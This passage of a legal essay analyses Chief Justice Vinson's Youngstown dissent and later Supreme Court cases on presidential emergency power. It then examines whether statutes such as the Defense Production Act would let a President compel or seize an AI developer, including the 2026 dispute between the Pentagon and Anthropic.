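But the strike of June and July happened under different conditions from the one Truman prevented in April. By seizing the mills he gained another 55 days of production, or about 12 million tons of steel at February's rate, less the output lost when the union briefly walked out after Judge Pine's ruling. Users of steel presumably went into June better supplied than they would have been in April. The strike also ended after seven and a half weeks, too soon to disprove Fowler's prediction that nearly all weapons production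 would be paralyzed after about eight.

Truman also did not know on 8 April how the summer would go. His advisers were unanimous that a strike would gravely endanger national security, and supplies of some kinds of ammunition were already low, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. It would be unfair to fault him for believing them hours before the mills were due to close. It is also unclear whether the companies would have accepted $5 a ton in April, before a long strike had cost them anything.

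Hindsight is a fairer test of the later weeks. If the power lasts only as long as the emergency, someone has to keep checking that the emergency still exists. Officials had sworn their affidavits about the danger before Judge Pine ruled in April, and Vinson was still relying on those affidavits on 2 June. By then Truman had spent almost eight weeks in a position to find out which military orders the mills needed to fill, and to ask the companies and the union for the promise he obtained a week later.

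## What has happened to the theory since 1952?

Courts have mostly ignored Vinson's dissent. Lawyers arguing about *Youngstown* now usually focus on Jackson's three categories, and a President who acts without Congress tries to stay out of the third. But parts of Vinson's reasoning have reappeared under other names, and the Supreme Court has sometimes reached results he would have liked.

### Two readings of the case

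Edward Corwin, a leading scholar of the presidency, attacked the majority in *The Steel Seizure Case: A Judicial Brick Without Straw* (1953). He thought history did not support Black's strict line between making laws and carrying them out. He also thought every justice except Black and Douglas would probably have accepted temporary presidential action in a serious emergency if the Taft-Hartley Act had not complicated the case.

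Corwin and Vinson agree on that general point. But the Taft-Hartley Act did exist, so Corwin's article gives little support to the steel seizure itself. He wanted Congress to check Presidents by acting promptly and writing emergency procedures in advance, which is more or less what it had done with Taft-Hartley in 1947.

Adler takes almost the opposite view and celebrates Youngstown for holding a President to the law during a war. He compares the government's position with the Case of Ship Money (1637), in which Charles I claimed that the king alone could judge whether the kingdom was in danger and how to respond. The comparison is fair to Holmes Baldridge, who defended the seizure before Judge Pine. When Pine asked whether the President's power would be unlimited in a great enough emergency, Baldridge supposed it would, "if you carry it to its logical conclusion", and agreed that courts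 could not review whether there was an emergency. The comparison is much less fair to Vinson, who assumed that courts could review the emergency and tied the President's power to programs that Congress had enacted.

### The claims against Iran

The Supreme Court probably came closest to Vinson's method in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In January 1981 Iran released the last 52 Americans it had taken hostage at the US embassy in 1979. As part of the deal for their release, the United States agreed to end lawsuits that American companies had brought against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Ronald Reagan suspended the claims by executive order. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, argued that he lacked the power to do so.

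The Court found no statute that authorized Reagan to suspend the lawsuits. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President control foreign property and transactions after he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, but the Court held that its terms did not cover the suspension. Under a strict application of Black's opinion, Reagan should have lost.

The Court ruled for him anyway. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress "cannot anticipate and legislate with regard to every possible action" a President may find necessary. He reasoned that closely related statutes may "invite" the President to act on his own responsibility when they show that Congress wanted him to have broad discretion. Rehnquist found that invitation in the "general tenor" of the laws on foreign emergencies and claims. He also relied on the long history of Presidents settling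 claims against foreign governments, which Congress had known about and never disapproved.

Like Rehnquist's opinion in *Dames & Moore*, Vinson's dissent started without an authorizing statute and drew on a body of related laws and a history of presidential practice. The legal scholar Harold Koh wrote in 1990 that *Dames & Moore* had in effect followed the *Youngstown* dissent, but he later backed away from this view. Rehnquist knew the steel case well because he had clerked for Jackson in 1952.

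But Rehnquist asked what could be inferred from related statutes about this particular kind of action, a question Vinson largely avoided. Congress had passed a law in 1949 for handling the money from claims settlements, so it had accepted the practice and built on it. Asking the same question about seizing plants to stop strikes leads to the 1947 vote and the conditions in the Selective Service Act. Rehnquist's method would probably have led to Frankfurter's conclusion in 1952.

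The companies with claims against Iran also lost less than the steel companies did, because they could still pursue their money before the tribunal even though they could no longer use American courts. Rehnquist stressed several times that the decision was narrow and offered no general guidelines.

### The completion power

The most serious attempt to rehabilitate Vinson came from Jack Goldsmith and John Manning in *The President's Completion Power* (2006). They define the completion power as the President's power to settle the "incidental details" of carrying out a program that Congress has enacted, even if Congress has not authorized him to fill them in. Congress can take the power away in a particular area by forbidding some means or by specifying how the President must carry out a statute.

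A 1926 act let the Secretary of State issue passports under rules made by the President, but had no provision for refusing them for particular countries. The State Department later refused to validate passports for travel to Cuba. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), relying heavily on the department's past practice of restricting travel to certain areas.

The completion power does not fit neatly into Jackson's categories. The President is not acting with authorization, as in the first category, but he is not acting in a complete absence of legislation either, because there has to be a statute for him to complete. Goldsmith and Manning think that Vinson described this kind of power more fully than anyone else, in a "neglected dissent", and that later practice has partly vindicated him. They found examples in several areas of law:

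| Area | What Congress had provided | What the executive added | Who was directly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passports | Power to issue them under the President's rules | Limits on travel to Cuba | Travelers who needed a government document |
| Claims against Iran | Related laws on foreign emergencies and claims | Suspension of lawsuits | Private companies |
| Military death sentences | A code that allowed them and let the President limit punishments | Factors that a court-martial must consider | Members of the armed forces |
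| Force abroad | Money for forces that can be sent anywhere | Deployments to places such as Haiti, Somalia and Bosnia | The armed forces, and people abroad |
| Prosecution | Criminal and regulatory statutes | Choices about which violations to pursue | Government lawyers, and people suspected of violations |
| Regulation | Many statutes telling agencies to make rules | A requirement to weigh costs against benefits | Federal agencies |
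| Unclear statutes | Ambiguous wording | An agency's reasonable interpretation, which courts then accepted | Regulated businesses |

The arguments for using force abroad are the closest to Vinson's. Justice Department lawyers have reasoned that when Congress pays for forces that can operate anywhere in the world, it gives the President considerable discretion over how to use them. Vinson similarly argued that because Congress had paid for weapons, the President had the power to keep steel in production. Presidential lawyers also relied on the duty to carry out international commitments, including the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization's founding treaty during the Vietnam War. But the President already commands the armed forces, whereas Truman did not control the steel mills until he seized them.

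The clearest case of the executive branch using the dissent involves regulation. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to ensure, as far as the law allowed, that the benefits of new regulations outweighed their costs. Most of the statutes the agencies were carrying out did not require this. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, defended the order under the Take Care Clause, quoting Vinson's line about the President's duty to execute a "mass of legislation". President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with one that kept the same basic approach.

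The example of unclear statutes came from *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Even in 2006, most scholars thought this rule depended on what Congress wanted and had little to do with the President's own power. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. The President keeps his discretion over his own subordinates, but the theory has lost the example with the widest effect on private business.

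### An answer to the Necessary and Proper Clause

Goldsmith and Manning also addressed the Necessary and Proper Clause, which Black had relied on and Vinson had left out. Koh argued that the clause leaves no room for a presidential completion power, because the framers knew how to grant such a power expressly and gave it to Congress.

Goldsmith and Manning reply that Congress would probably have had some choice of means even without the Necessary and Proper Clause. Supporters of the Constitution had argued that a power to do something implies the means of doing it, and Chief Justice Marshall said something similar in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Goldsmith and Manning reason that the President's powers should also carry some implied means. They accept that Congress has the final say over those means, but find it implausible that Congress could write down every detail of every program in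 advance.

This is a good argument for letting the President supply details. If Congress creates a benefit and forgets to say which form applicants should fill in, somebody has to design one. But Congress can easily decide whether the President may take over an industry, as its many seizure statutes show, and can do so in a sentence. The practical need that justifies the completion power therefore weakens as the gap in the statute gets bigger.

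### Could a seizure be an incidental detail?

Goldsmith and Manning say that Vinson may have had the right framework but applied it wrongly, and that the justices who relied on Congress's own procedures have a strong claim to have decided the case correctly. They do not claim that Truman should have won, and they say they do not endorse the reasoning in all of their examples.

They suggest three limits on the power. The President cannot act against a statute, and a court has to ask whether Congress ruled out other methods by setting out a detailed one. The power may not apply where the Constitution gives a subject to Congress alone. Long practice helps mark the line between filling in a law and making a new one.

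A seizure like Truman's is hard to reconcile with all three limits. Congress had provided detailed procedures for strikes and for taking property. The practice of seizing plants without a statute was short and mostly confined to wartime. The limit on powers that belong to Congress alone is a problem because those powers include appropriating money. In Goldsmith and Manning's example, Congress orders two aircraft carriers but votes enough money for only one, and the President cannot appropriate the rest himself to complete the program. A President who seizes a plant draws no money from the Treasury, but he does create a debt that Congress never agreed to, which was Douglas's objection in 1952.

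The word "incidental" causes another difficulty. If Congress authorizes the President to seize a plant without saying which official should run it, his choice of the Secretary of Commerce is incidental. The seizure itself is hard to describe that way, because it changes who controls a large business and imposes obligations on owners and workers who had none under the original program.

In 1791, when Congress was debating whether it could charter a national bank, James Madison warned that if people may link one remote implication to another, the chain will eventually reach every subject of legislation. Vinson's argument is such a chain, running from money for tanks to control of the mills. Each link is reasonable, but by the end the President has a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant.

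As a general theory, the completion power probably does not authorize the seizure of a private company. *Dames & Moore* is the only example that comes close, because the President interfered directly with private property claims. But he had decades of practice to rely on and was dealing with a foreign government.

Goldsmith and Manning's *The Protean Take Care Clause* later listed the completion power among five doctrines in the case law on the Take Care Clause, along with the rule that the President may not dispense with the laws. The clause therefore supports a President who is filling a gap but counts against one who is avoiding a procedure. The two sides in *Youngstown* disagreed about which of these Truman was doing.

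### Monaghan's protective power

Henry Monaghan argued in *The Protective Power of the Presidency* (1993) for a different presidential power, that of protecting the people, property and operations of the federal government without waiting for a statute. His model was *Neagle*, in which the President provided a guard for a federal judge.

Monaghan's theory would justify much of what Presidents do in emergencies, such as sending guards to a threatened federal building, but not most of what Vinson wanted. Monaghan took *Youngstown* to mean that, except perhaps under some specific constitutional power, a President "has no inherent power to invade private rights" and needs authority from Congress to do so. The steel mills were private property, and the threat to them was a lawful strike.

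A lawyer could stretch the theory by arguing that the defense program is itself a government operation, so anything it depends on deserves the same protection. The President could then protect a government contract by taking over the contractor, and Monaghan's distinction between protecting the government and invading private rights would mean very little. Goldsmith and Manning accept Monaghan's statement "as far as it goes", but add that it leaves open how specific the authority from Congress has to be. They think Vinson has had some success on that question.

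### Hamdan and Medellín

Two later decisions show what happens when Congress has specified a method, or has not yet turned an obligation into law.

*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) concerned President George W. Bush's plan to try Salim Hamdan, a Guantánamo Bay prisoner who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, before a military commission. Bush began with much stronger statutory support than Truman had, because Congress had authorized the use of force after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, five to three, because the commission did not follow Congress's requirements in the code of military justice. The Court cited Jackson's opinion in stating that a President may not disregard limits Congress has properly placed on his powers.

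Goldsmith and Manning consider *Youngstown* compatible with a completion power, since the President had acted against a method that Congress had prescribed. They concede that the Court read the statutes much more restrictively than its earlier decisions on military and foreign affairs would have suggested. *Hamdan* weakens Vinson's argument that Congress's large commitments to defense should affect how courts treat its more detailed rules. In that case, a broad authorization to use force did not loosen the detailed rules on military trials.

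*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) tested the idea that a President may use his own means to carry out a treaty. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts in a memorandum to comply, but Texas refused.

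The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three. It held that the treaties behind the international judgment were not enforceable as domestic law until Congress made them so, and the President therefore had no law to execute. The government had not relied on the Take Care Clause, which Chief Justice John Roberts called a wise concession because the clause lets a President execute laws, not make them. Roberts also said that cases like *Dames & Moore* concerned a narrow and very old practice of settling claims.

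*Medellín* weakens one of Vinson's main historical arguments. He used the arrest of Jonathan Robbins to show that a President may choose how to carry out a treaty if Congress has not. After *Medellín*, that argument holds only for treaties that already have the force of domestic law. The United Nations Charter and the defense treaties, with which Vinson opened his dissent, would not on their own give a President that power.

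After the Supreme Court's ruling, Medellín asked it to postpone his execution so that Congress would have time to pass a law. Vinson had compared the steel seizure to a judicial stay, which would hold the situation in place until Congress decided. Medellín was asking for an actual stay, to prevent an irreversible harm. The Court refused, five to four, noting that Congress had done no more than introduce a bill in the four months since the ruling. Texas executed him in August 2008. A court that would not delay an execution because Congress might act is unlikely to accept the mere possibility of legislation as a reason for a President to hold private property.

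### Presidential immunity

*Trump v. United States* (2024) is more favorable to Presidents, but on a different question. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a former President cannot be prosecuted for using the powers that the Constitution gives to him alone, has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and has none for unofficial ones. Such rulings matter here because, according to *Implied Presidential and Congressional Powers*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, the indictment of a President raises a question of implied power as well as the question of immunity that people usually focus on.

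Chief Justice Roberts used Jackson's framework throughout his opinion in Trump v. United States (2024). He took from it the idea that some presidential powers are "conclusive and preclusive", so that neither Congress nor the courts may interfere with them. He also gave Truman's seizure of the steel mills as an example of a President exceeding his authority. The decision therefore offers no support for the view that a seizure would be lawful.

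The Court went further than the completion power by treating decisions about which crimes to investigate and prosecute as belonging to the President alone. In Goldsmith and Manning's account, Congress can override the President's gap-filling, although they were unsure how far this applied to criminal prosecutions.

A President who seized property unlawfully would also probably have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution, because he would be acting officially. In the 1850s an army officer who wrongly seized a wagon train faced a judgment against him personally. But the steel companies sued Sawyer for an order to stop the seizure, which did not require prosecuting Truman, and *Trump v. United States* does not prevent such lawsuits.

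### Emergency tariffs and major questions

The most recent major test of presidential emergency power is the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In 2025 President Donald Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled against him, six to three, holding that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

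The government made no argument like Vinson's. It conceded that a President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime and relied entirely on the statute. The concession was probably unavoidable, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to tax. Because of the concession, the Court did not decide what a President may do under Article II when a program Congress enacted is about to fail.

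Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a President or agency that claims Congress granted it an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization. The Court had already used it to reject a pause on evictions during the Covid pandemic, a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the tariff case.

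The doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, so it does not directly apply to Vinson's theory, which claimed a power under the Constitution. Gorsuch said in a separate opinion that the doctrine does not apply when a President uses only his own constitutional powers, and that it may carry less force when his powers overlap with those of Congress. His examples of overlap included military affairs, since Congress raises armies and the President commands them. Vinson could have described supplying steel for the war in Korea as a similar overlap, although six justices in 1952 did not think this allowed Truman to seize the mills.

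But it is difficult to hold both views at once. If Congress must use clear words to give a President a vast power by statute, it would be strange if he could get the same power from budgets and general policies that don't mention it. Vinson inferred the power to seize from the size and importance of Congress's programs, whereas the three justices thought that the greater the stakes, the more reason there was to expect Congress to decide for itself.

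They also refused to make an exception for emergencies. The government had argued that courts should read emergency statutes generously because such laws exist to give the President room to respond. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument in the student loan case. Roberts answered the government with Jackson's warning from *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He added that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. That record makes it harder to rely on a President's promise that a measure is temporary.

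The government also claimed in 2025 that courts could not review the President's declaration of an emergency, whereas Vinson had been willing to assume that they could. In this respect its position was closer to Baldridge's than to Vinson's, though unlike Baldridge it had a statute to rely on. Roberts objected that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the President, a problem Truman's opponents in Congress also faced in 1952.

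Gorsuch's opinion cites an English case that bears closely on Vinson's theory. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine borrowed money on the owners' credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that he had no authority to do so, even in a case of necessity, because the owners had not expressly given it to him. Gorsuch regards Congress as the owner and the executive as its manager. The comparison cannot settle the matter because, as Vinson would have said, the President's office comes from the Constitution, not Congress. It is still relevant because Vinson defended the seizure as a way to carry out Congress's wishes.

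The dissenters in the tariff case would have given Presidents more latitude. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to statutes on foreign affairs, and cited *Dames & Moore* in support. The Supreme Court replied that *Dames & Moore* was "exceedingly narrow" and had nothing to do with tariffs. So even the dissenters were arguing about how broadly to read a statute. The Court's reply also makes *Dames & Moore*, the decision Vinson's supporters would most like to build on, harder to extend.

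### What the dissent is worth in court

A dissent does not bind any court, so nobody can cite Vinson's as authority for taking private property. A judge ruling on a new seizure that no statute authorized would begin with the majority opinion in *Youngstown*, and in practice with Jackson's categories, which the Supreme Court has used repeatedly since. A government lawyer may still quote Vinson for his reasoning, as the Office of Legal Counsel did in 1981, and a judge may find it persuasive.

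Vinson's method is most useful to a President who is carrying out a statute that doesn't specify the means, already controls the people or equipment he needs, and can show that earlier Presidents did the same without objection from Congress. It is least useful where Congress has set a procedure, because even Goldsmith and Manning would then expect the President to follow it.

In a real emergency on a subject Congress had never addressed, the government would probably do better to start its argument with Justice Clark, who left room for emergency action and still voted with the majority.

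## What powers and programs has Congress given the President over AI developers?

Clark would have asked first whether Congress had set a procedure for handling the crisis, while Vinson would have started with whether a program Congress had enacted was about to fail. Both questions are about statutes, so the case for or against seizing an AI developer starts with what Congress has passed.

By December 2026 Congress had funded a good deal of military AI through laws that name purposes such as shipbuilding and drones but let the Defense Department choose the supplier. It had given the President strong powers to make companies sell to the government. The President also still had two old powers to seize plants, which suit factories much better than AI companies.

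### Military AI in the budget

Some of the clearest funding Congress has enacted is in the July 2025 budget law, which Republicans passed through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It includes $450 million for applying autonomy and AI to naval shipbuilding, $250 million to expand Cyber Command's work on AI and $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems. These provisions do not name any developer. That summer the Defense Department also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

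Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year defense appropriation. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law, continues funding at the 2026 rate until 11 December. Under its terms, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the Defense Department may not start a project that had no funding in 2026 or raise production above the rate that the 2026 money supported. The Senate passed the resolution 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

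These limits matter for a theory that rests on what Congress has funded. A President could cite AI programs already under way, but hardly a new one that Congress had postponed. If running a seized developer required new defense funding, the ban on new projects would probably be an obstacle. A developer with enough revenue might not need that funding, just as the steel mills did not.

The larger sums are still proposals. The administration's request for 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drone production, both through another reconciliation law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate committee's own bill totals about $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and would give an extra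 $3 billion to a Pentagon group that develops and buys drones. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the appropriations and the yearly defense authorization act as uncertain, and warned that the Pentagon might spend the whole year on stopgap funding. Vinson also cited a pending request, but he could point to far more money that Congress had already approved.

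The comparison with steel is weakest on how hard the supplier is to replace. Every tank and shell needed steel, and only the steel industry could provide it in quantity. With several developers under contract, the military could in principle move its work from one company's model to another's. That might take months if it has built software around one model and has to test the replacement, so suddenly losing access to a model could still hurt the military.

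### What a rated order can compel

The President's strongest current tool is Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). It lets the government issue a rated order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other business. The law professor Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that one short provision contains two rather different powers.

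The power to set priorities lets the government have its orders for a company's existing products filled first. An AI company would have to serve the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's, with the same model its other customers use. Agencies routinely use this power, including for software and IT services.

The second power lets the President require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the Covid pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that Presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea, so courts have said little about how far it goes.

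To issue an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the President only has to judge that it is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He does not need a war or a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds that he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that he cannot meet defense needs otherwise without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The report treats these findings as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute attaches them to controls on the general distribution of a material, so an order for one company's AI service probably does not need them.

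Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) almost certainly covers AI services, because the act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. President Biden also issued an order that used the act's separate information-gathering power to require AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump later rescinded the order, but Biden's use of the act still makes it harder for a company to claim that the DPA has nothing to do with AI.

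It is much less clear whether the government can make a company build something new. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, although the department can direct otherwise. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think the government can make companies accept such orders. Baker thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant this power, and the major questions doctrine, which three justices relied on in February's tariff ruling, supports the same conclusion.

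Under a rated order, a company keeps its managers, its computers and its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the government pays for what it gets. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, but the President cannot respond to a refusal by taking over the business. The closest he could come is to use his power to allocate facilities, which he might use to direct most of a developer's computing capacity to defense work. The company would still possess its computers but have little say over what they did.

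### A law that keeps almost expiring

The original DPA of 1950 gave the President broader powers than the current act does. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let Title II, on requisitioning property, and Title IV, on price and wage control, expire in 1953, along with the titles on labor disputes and on consumer and real estate credit. Congress has since added a section that bars interpreting the act to allow wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution.

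Vinson's argument would now lack two of its parts, because Congress has no price control program in force and the Defense Production Act (DPA) no longer includes a requisition power. Vinson said the seizure had saved two programs, one of which was price control. He also cited the DPA's property powers as evidence that Congress accepted the taking of property for defense. A lawyer today would have to rely on the much older plant-seizure statutes for that point and explain why Congress gave up the requisition power and never restored it to the DPA.

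The remaining parts of the act depend on short extensions. They lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026. The yearly defense authorization act then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap funding law extended them again, to 11 December 2026, without otherwise changing the act. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

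Four sections of the Defense Production Act, including the ban on price controls, have no expiry date, according to an earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I is not among them. If it lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, though they can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating.

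A lapse in the middle of a crisis would both help and hurt the President's constitutional argument. He would have one fewer procedure to follow, which would help him with a judge who reasons like Clark. But he would also be claiming, on his own authority, a power over industry that Congress had just allowed to expire. Frankfurter would probably have read the lapse as a decision by Congress to withhold that power, as he read the 1947 vote.

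The administration has mostly used the less coercive parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) this year. In April Trump invoked Title III, which covers loans, purchases and subsidies, for a series of energy projects. In June he used the provision on voluntary agreements to speed up munitions production after the fighting with Iran, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. In October the administration said it would use DPA money to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

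### The powers to seize a plant

Three other laws come closer to a seizure. All of them predate the modern AI industry by decades, and none has an expiry date.

| Law | When the President may use it | What he may do | Does it cover AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | When he judges it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Compel a company to accept and prioritize orders, and allocate its services and facilities | Existing AI services, almost certainly; new models are doubtful |
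| Selective Service Act, section 18 (now 50 U.S.C. 3816) | When a company refuses or fails to fill an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces | Take possession of its plant, mine or other facility and run it for the government's needs | Doubtful, because the section refers to "articles or materials" |
| Industrial-mobilization provision of Title 10 | In war or when war is imminent, if a company refuses an order | Take possession of a plant that can make arms or necessary supplies, for a fair rental | Doubtful, because the provision is about manufacturing |
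| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | After he declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | Block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | Foreign dealings in it, yes; it gives no power to run an American company |

Truman threatened to use Section 18 at the end of the steel strike. Its main advantage for a President is that he can use it in peacetime if the company refuses or fails to fill an order. The text still requires him to consult the National Security Resources Board first, but Eisenhower abolished the board in 1953 and gave its functions to another office, so the requirement is unlikely to cause a long delay.

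The wording is a bigger problem. An AI model on a disk could perhaps be an "article", but most customers, including the military, buy access to a model that runs on computers elsewhere, which looks like a service. There is some precedent for reading the words broadly, since the appeals court in the Montgomery Ward case applied similar language in the 1943 seizure act to a chain of stores, but it did so during a world war.

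Congress must also have authorized procurement of the goods exclusively for the armed forces. A model that a company built for classified military networks might qualify. A general product that civilians also use is less likely to qualify, unless a court accepts that only the government's purchase has to be military. The section allows the President to seize a facility belonging to the company that failed to deliver, but developers often rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies. A President who took over a developer's offices would therefore not automatically get the computers that run its models. He might have to place separate orders with the cloud companies and wait for them to refuse too.

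The Title 10 provision gives the Secretary of Defense, acting for the President, a similar power to place compulsory orders. A company must fill these orders before others, and if it refuses to fill them or to sell at a price the Secretary finds reasonable, the government can take its plant. A court might read the broad term "necessary supplies" to include software. But "plant" and "manufacture" give the government little support for seizing a research company with several thousand employees and no factory.

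The words "time of war" are also a problem, because Congress last declared war in 1942. During the fighting with Iran this year, a President could have argued that the country was effectively at war or that a wider war was imminent. Truman's lawyers did not make that argument about Korea, a much larger undeclared war.

IEEPA applies to almost any kind of property, and a foreign investor's interest in a company can be enough to bring a transaction under it. The President could use it to block a foreign buyer from acquiring a developer, or perhaps to stop a transfer of model weights abroad, though the act exempts some informational materials. But he can take ownership of property under the act only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under foreign attack, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that the word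 "regulate" in the act does not include a power to tax, so the Court is unlikely to read it to include a power to manage an American company.

These laws deal mainly with a company that will not sell to the government. If a developer refused the Pentagon's orders, the laws would supply much of the procedure that Clark thought a President had to follow. They would help little if the company were willing to sell but about to go bankrupt, or if thieves were about to copy its weights.

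### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the administration came close to testing Title I against an AI developer that refused its terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, barred customers from using them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had accepted those two limits in its contract. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

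Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If Hegseth only wanted Claude without the limits in the contract, the government could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms, and could cite its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits were part of the service, and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the allocation language somewhat favored the government, though neither side had an easy case.

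Hegseth might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety behavior. That looks much more like ordering a new product. In a similar dispute, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the government was relying on an old procedural law that gives much weaker support than the DPA. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question, because a company might argue that its decisions about how a model should behave express its own values.

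Hegseth did not issue a DPA order when the deadline passed. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its contracts on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, issued under a different statute, while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned the government's power to stop buying from a company, not a power to take it over.

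Even before the deadline, Hegseth had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein pointed out that this conflicted with the threat to use the DPA, which is for things the national defense cannot do without. The later ban makes the contradiction worse. A President who wanted to seize Anthropic because military programs depended on Claude would have to explain why he had told every agency to stop using it. He could say that circumstances had changed, or that the ban had shown how hard Claude was to replace, but he would need evidence.

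The threat may have been useful even though Hegseth never acted on it. Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat changed how companies behaved, and that other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Truman could not use a similar threat against the steel companies, partly because they were already selling the government all the steel it wanted and the dispute was over pay and prices.

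### Buying shares, and proposals for a national project

The government has also started buying stakes in companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The following month the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. Both companies agreed to these deals, and neither is a frontier AI developer.

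A purchase like this avoids the problem that divided the justices in 1952, because an owner who sells willingly has no grounds to sue. The government still needs money or authority from Congress, and a minority stake gives it much less control than Sawyer had over the mills. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would limit the use of the DPA for equity investments.

Calls for the government to run frontier AI development itself predate the Anthropic dispute. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. It also recommended that the Defense Department give the AI industry its highest priority rating under the DPA. The commission envisioned large contracts with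 the leading companies, which would have remained privately owned. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in 2025. They expected China to see it as a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage or worse.

Neither position depends on a President taking over a developer on his own authority. The commission made its proposal to Congress and asked it for the money. Rozenshtein argued that the Anthropic dispute arose because Congress had never set rules for military AI, and that a Cold War production statute was a poor way to settle them.

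### What Congress might do next

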